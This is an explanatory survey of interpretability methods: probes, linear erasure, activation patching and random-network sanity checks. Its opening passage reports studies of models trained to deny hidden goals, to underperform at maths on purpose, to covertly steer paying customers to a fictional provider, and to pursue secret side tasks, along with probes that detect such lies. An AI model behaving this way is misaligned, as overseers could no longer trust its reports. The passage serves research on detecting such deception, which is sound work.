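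About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The model's final reply is then honest or a lie depending on what came before:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Final reply is |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | A lie |
| False | Yes | A lie |
| False | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the truth of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label alone. A probe has to combine them to predict it, much as Jayabahu's mixed probe had to work for both allies and rivals. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the dataset for length and number of messages. The dataset is still mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

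Probes trained on FIBS did well at monitoring AI agents that were secretly working on a side task. The best reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions.

To test lies that a reader could not detect from the text alone, Hollinsworth and colleagues needed a working definition of belief. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove the pressure to deny it, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

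Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide a belief about the user's gender. These scores are much better than chance, but so are those of a simple baseline, which asks each model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of replies admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe, so reading these models' activations added little to asking the question and measuring how confidently they answered.

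On the remaining model, which underperforms at maths, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report a similar result for the model they built themselves, which steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe separated the model's false denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" that it has no such goal.

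This explanation is plausible, but it makes the probe hard to refute. If a missed lie can always count as a sincere statement by another character, only evidence from outside the probe can show that the probe has failed. Cooney and colleagues had such evidence for the maths model, because on 94% of new questions it reasoned about underperforming. But this evidence only shows what the model considers while solving a maths problem, and it may consider something else when someone asks whether it cheats.

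## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can accurately detect the property it is named for even if the model never uses that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a property that could not help the model. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They trained one model only on pairs from a standard dataset whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so the model could not use it to choose an answer. They trained a comparison model on equally many ordinary pairs, then trained a probe on each model's sentence vectors to distinguish past from present tense.

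For one type of recurrent network, a probe for tense (where guessing gives 50%) reached 82.9% accuracy on the comparison model and 82.8% on a model trained only on the past tense. A probe for singular or plural subjects reached 79.5% on the comparison model and 78.8% on a model trained only on sentences with singular subjects. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, a tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

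The filter's tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this information without getting worse at the task, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant properties when they have spare capacity.

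### Removing the property

To test whether a model uses a property, an experimenter can remove it from the activations and see what happens to the output:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $u$.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along $u$:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u=(I-uu^{\top})h.$$

3. Let the model finish its computation from $h'$ and measure how much the output changes.
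4. Repeat the procedure with a random direction in place of $u$, since any damage to the activations may change the output.

After step 2, $u\cdot h'=0$ for every input, so this probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still find the property along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained probes one after another, removing the directions each one used, until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

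They applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this experiment its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
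| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the information it detected (magnitude 0.09, $p=0.87$).

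Six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy is unrelated to the damage from removing a property, and the raw damage mostly reflects how many directions were removed. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Subtracting the damage from removing the same number of random directions makes fine-grained part of speech the most important property and drops grammatical relations to fourth. The rank correlation with probe accuracy then rises to about 0.58, which could easily occur by chance with so few properties. The phrase markers are better evidence, because a single property that a probe finds easily and the model does not need is enough to show that probe accuracy does not imply use.

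Even that example depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as happens in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy at predicting the word from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removals lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively.

Removal can also take out more than the experimenter intended. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

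When removal changes nothing, the model may have used the property in an earlier layer, or something else may have taken over. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to work by McGrath and colleagues, who found backup components in language models that are normally inactive but respond when an experimenter disables another component. An invented network shows how a backup can hide a cause. For a positive input $x$, let one component compute $a=x$ and let the output be

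$$y=a+\max(0,\;x-a).$$

Normally the second term is zero and $a$ supplies the whole output. If an experimenter sets $a$ to zero, the second term becomes $x$ and the output stays the same.

### Exact linear erasure

Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions from the activations to erase a yes/no property such as whether a word starts a phrase. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases such a property in one step. The formula relies on a proof that linear predictors do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. Making the means equal is therefore enough to erase the property for linear predictors, and LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

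For a yes/no property, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' mean activations, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which I assume is invertible only to simplify the notation. The formula then reduces to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards one group, after allowing for the directions in which activations vary most. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ from each activation makes the group means equal.

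Making the group means equal does not remove every trace of the property. Suppose that, along some direction, the activations of one group take the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, while those of the other group are always 0. Both means are 0, but the first group ranks higher in three quarters of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out more generally that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the means are equal. A later layer could also separate these groups nonlinearly, by checking whether the value is zero. For deep networks, *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing the property at every layer in turn, which also removes any linear signal that a layer rebuilds from what remains.

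### Activation patching

Removal can leave a model with activations that no real input would produce. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies an activation from another input. Makelov and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves one component's activation on this sentence, then substitutes it for the same component's activation when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

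To test a single direction, such as a probe's, the experimenter copies only the part of the activation along it. With $v$ as the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ as the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* measures how often patches have the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose a network receives two pairs of numbers and answers "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. A researcher proposes that the network first computes whether the numbers in the first pair match and stores the result in a particular place.

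| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5, 8 | Yes | No | No |
| 2, 7, 4, 4 | No | Yes | No |
| First input, with "first pair equal?" copied from the second | No | No | Yes |

The researcher runs the network on the first input, replaces the activation at the proposed place with the one from the second input, and checks whether the answer changes to "yes". A patch that only copied the second input's answer would fail this test, because both inputs give "no" on their own. The accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

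Researchers often do not know where to patch. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a larger subspace, where patching makes the model give the predicted answers.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction can work without carrying anything in normal operation. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

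$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

Patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5. The difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs has activated $h_2$, a pathway that no input uses without the patch.

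Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction for name order in that MLP and in the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all components so far. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell, where a fall of 100% leaves no preference on average.

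| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference (%) | Wrong name predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct preference, but replacing one direction inside it cut the preference almost in half. Removing the part of that direction that has no connection to the rest of the network eliminated most of this effect.

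In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a test that drops the disconnected part would also reject $h_3$, the one unit in the three-unit network that really carries the signal. Its direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. The full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but the connected part alone moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

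That figure comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. If the experimenter rescales the connected parts to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep their full effect, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Neither version of the test can identify $h_3$, so the small example does not show how well the test works in GPT-2.

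Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery. The patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas their own work on another model routinely reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

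The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a representation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals for name order that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover. Even on their view, the layer as a whole does not normally supply the model with the name order, since replacing its entire activation did not move the answer in the expected direction.

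### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' activations and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

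$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The effects along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed this total only if the others have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

The simplest example of a dormant pathway has two dimensions. The input changes only the first coordinate, $\Delta=(1,0)$, and the output depends only on the second, $w=(0,1)$. Patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the diagonal has an effect of 0.5, and patching along the perpendicular diagonal has an effect of −0.5.

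DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. On film reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction had three times that effect. They then changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input. This brought the effects of the learned directions close to that target across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At most sites inside the network, ordinary DAS produced a larger effect than patching the whole state, including at some sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

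Directions from ordinary probes are less exposed to this problem because they are not selected for their effect on the output. If every pair of inputs shifts the state along the same line, patching along a difference-of-means direction has, to first order, the same effect as patching the whole state. That direction is therefore safer than one optimised to change the answer for testing whether the model uses what a probe finds.

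A direction can be meaningful even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction had the larger effect (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the direction carried name order. The excess shows only that some of the measured effect does not occur when the whole activation is replaced with the one from the other input.

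### Many algorithms for one network

DAS normally searches only for linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by letting a flexible function first translate the activations into new coordinates. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

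The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every layer can produce every possible answer. A flexible enough function can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by recovering the input from the activation, working out the algorithm's variable, and choosing a patched activation that gives the required answer.

A proof that such a function exists does not show that training will find one that works on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether it does. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task that requires choosing between two names. On held-out sentences, flexible functions reached 100% accuracy even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Flexible functions also reached over 80% on random networks for the number-pair task. On the name task, linear functions came close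 to perfect accuracy only after the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

A high score is therefore informative largely because the search is restricted to linear representations. This restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, so the search can miss a variable stored another way. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the debate over how powerful a probe should be, and they know of no principled way to choose the right complexity.

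Many explanations can pass even strict tests on very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network might compute "at least one, but not both", or it might compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

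The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list every circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also tested two proposed algorithms. Both fitted the network, and there were 159 ways to locate them in it with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences among these circuits and interpretations, although it might explain why other circuits change when a researcher resamples the data.

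The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. These networks are far simpler than language models, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over. A researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs a unique explanation, but the paper points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need one.

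### What a successful patch establishes

A successful patch shows that changing the activation in this way changes the output. Showing that the direction carries the named concept when the model runs normally requires further evidence, such as which components write the information and which read it.

Makelov and colleagues had such an account for the residual stream, because earlier work had identified the attention heads that write the repeated name's position there and those that read it to choose a name. They used only the reading heads to calculate the direction that most strongly shifts attention from one name to the other. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 111.5%, even though they had not optimised the direction to change the model's answer.

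A pathway that the model normally uses may still carry a different concept from the one the direction is named after. In Jayabahu's game, the model should tell allies the secret bit and tell rivals the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same on ally trials, and a direction fitted only to those trials could carry either one. Patching it between two ally trials with different bits could change the model's answer in both cases.

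An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by patching the value along the direction from an ally trial into a rival trial, with a true bit of 1 in both. If the direction carries the true bit, its value is the same in both trials, so the model should still give the rival the false answer, 0. If the direction carries the prescribed answer, the patch should make the model give the rival the true answer, 1.

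## Running the same method on random networks

Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment functions scored perfectly on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Researchers can check any interpretability method the same way, by applying it to an untrained network. If the method scores just as high there as on the trained network, the score alone is not evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

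The strength of the evidence in a score $s$ is the ratio

$$\frac{P(s\mid\text{learned structure})}{P(s\mid\text{no learned structure})},$$

and random networks provide an estimate of the denominator. When the ratio is 1, the score is uninformative. The trained network may still have learned a great deal, and the method may even describe it correctly. It might find learned structure in the trained network and something trivial in the random one, and give both the same score.

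### Randomising an image classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows the attribution scores for an image's pixels as a picture. Some popular maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", even if it comes from a tool with no access to the classifier.

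In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

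The researchers compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. They tested the large photo classifier Inception v3 and small networks for images of digits and clothing.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | Passes |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average gradients | Passes |
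| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the previous two | Fails |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient or averaged gradient, multiplied by the pixel's value | Depends on the similarity measure |

For the last two methods, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird was still visible in the maps after several more blocks had been randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

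The bird stays visible because multiplying by the input copies the image into the map. Suppose a share $q$ of an image's pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, and two unrelated networks have gradients $u_i$ and $v_i$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The maps $x_iu_i$ and $x_iv_i$ have an expected correlation of zero. Without their signs, the correlation is

$$\operatorname{corr}(|xu|,|xv|)=\frac{m^2(1-q)}{1-m^2q},\qquad m^2=\frac{2}{\pi},$$

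where $m$ is the average size of a gradient. If a fifth of the pixels are lit, this gives 0.58, although the two maps have only the image in common. Someone who looks at which regions are bright will therefore see much more agreement than someone who checks which pixels count for or against the class.

A network's architecture can also produce plausible maps without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over the image and adds up the positive responses. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

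$$\sum_{k,\,l\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}}w_{kl}\,a_{i+k,\,j+l},$$

where $a$ is 1 for units that are active and 0 for the rest. In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges even when $w$ is random.

### Objections to the weight test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly. Most photos in ImageNet, the dataset used to train Inception v3, also show one centred object.

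They propose averaging over several tasks for which the same image could serve as an example:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]\,P(t\mid x).$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ a random network, and $P(t\mid x)$ the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. On this view, Adebayo and colleagues looked at only one natural task for each image.

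Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what part of the image a correct map should highlight. In one, a network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, they placed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks. In the espresso example, its map highlighted only the espresso photo, as did the plain gradient's.

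These results refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on example images, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They also did not show that the method is informative on ordinary photos, where its map hardly changes when the weights do. They conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass it on the new tasks.

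*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) objects to the order of randomisation and to the similarity measures. The test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers stay intact until the end, and units with large activations there will probably still contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape, but this lowers its score on the test. Noisy maps also score well, because two maps of random dots have almost no similarity.

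The choice of similarity measure still affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on a new image classifier and found more similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation. The test can identify a method whose output stays the same whatever the weights are, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that such a method is useless for debugging. But the test is a poor way to rank methods whose maps change, because a map that changes more is not necessarily more accurate.

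### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the check to sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

- the model with its initial weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
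- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each word a new random vector every time it occurs.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were where the latent had fired. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of these judgments, averaged over latents, was similar for the trained and random versions and near chance for the control. Scores for individual latents varied widely. Sixteen sample latents from the trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, with an average of 0.85, and sample latents from the control had scores such as 0.464, 0.503 and 0.565.

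The latents from random networks often respond to a single word. One fires on "trainers" and another, in layer 24, on "tasks", so a description that names the word can predict them well. Random weights preserve this information because they treat the same word in the same way each time. More generally, if an activation is a sum of a few features, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

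$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon,$$

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so there is little for a description to capture.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different words, using an entropy that is low when a latent fires on only one word. This entropy rises with depth in the trained models but stays low in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many words and still fitted their descriptions. One in layer 20 fires on parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie". Its entropy is 0.639, compared with 0.009 for a latent in the first layer, and its description still scores 0.900.

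The average description score therefore does not capture a real difference between trained and random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference by measuring agreement between seeds. The description scores of trained and random networks also do not always match. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier work had found that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations.

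### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An experimenter can also keep the trained network and randomise the tool used to interpret it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each artificial activation had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, each a random direction. The SAEs matched the data in both the total number of latents and the number active at a time.

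When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of these, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

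Differences in how often features fire in the experiment help explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. The frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, and compared them with three versions that were partly random:

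- The *frozen decoder* fixes the dictionary directions at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- The *frozen encoder* fixes the directions that decide when latents fire. The firing thresholds and the decoder still learn.

In the main results, a partly random SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes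 and how often the other facts stay the same.

The following scores are for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents. For the frozen decoder, the random directions had the same covariance as real activations.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
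| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every task. The main reported result for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the main result for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

### Whether the baselines are too strong

All three baselines learn part of their weights, so a close match could mean that the baseline is good, not that the test is bad. This matters most for the soft-frozen decoder. A direction of length 1 at the limit of the constraint can be written as

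$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,s,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $s$ is any direction at right angles to it. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. This makes a close match with the feature almost impossible, but leaves room for a substantial partial one.

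The encoder can also learn in both decoder baselines. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so these two baselines cannot show that learned firing patterns are no better than random ones. The frozen encoder is a fairer test, and it does worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

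The remaining gaps look small in the raw scores because an edit that changed nothing would still score 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. On editing, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the near-ties there provide very little information.

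The statistics also do not show equality. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so those that found no significant difference could easily have missed a real one.

This objection does not refute the result, though. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, a latent could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a learned direction, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. A good editing score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE's individual directions are the model's features, since directions that stay close to random also get one. The result is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the latents fire on meaningful patterns. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the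 evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs, and recommend reading the gap on each metric separately.

### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects such results to a well-known neuroscience experiment. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content. The analysis tested each of the scan's thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests at the 5% level, about 500 would be positive by chance.

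*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a BERT model with entirely random weights. The experiment computes the model's average activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, extracts their main directions of variation at each layer, and checks whether each direction correlates with the review's sentiment. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance from the random model's activations.

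Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but other false findings need different remedies. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error* means that the result varies with the seed, the sample or the settings, or that the analysis lacks a correction for many tests.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Linear probes for black and white Othello stones had this problem.
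- *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the small XOR network.
- *Mismatch between quantity and claim* means that the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by presenting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes the property.

The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what the probe measures and what it is taken to show. The probe may correctly show that sentiment is decodable, but only because the words of a review carry sentiment and random layers do not erase them. This does not show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

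### A formal test against random networks

A researcher can turn the comparison into a significance test:

1. Choose a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Randomise the network $B$ times. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including fitting the probe, to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
4. Calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

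If 2 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p=3/101$, or about 0.03. The 1 added to both numbers counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so $p$ would be 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number $B$ of random networks, but the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so it takes at least 20 random networks to get below 0.05 ($1/21$ is about 0.048).

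The test measures different things depending on what is randomised. Replacing all the weights with random values tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to what the vectors already contain. Shuffling the labels, rather than changing the network, tests whether the probe could have done as well by chance.

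*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. A linear probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the word vectors. The trained model was clearly better than the random ones in its final layers, which is evidence that it learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contain.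 Someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would have attributed all of the probe's accuracy to the layers.

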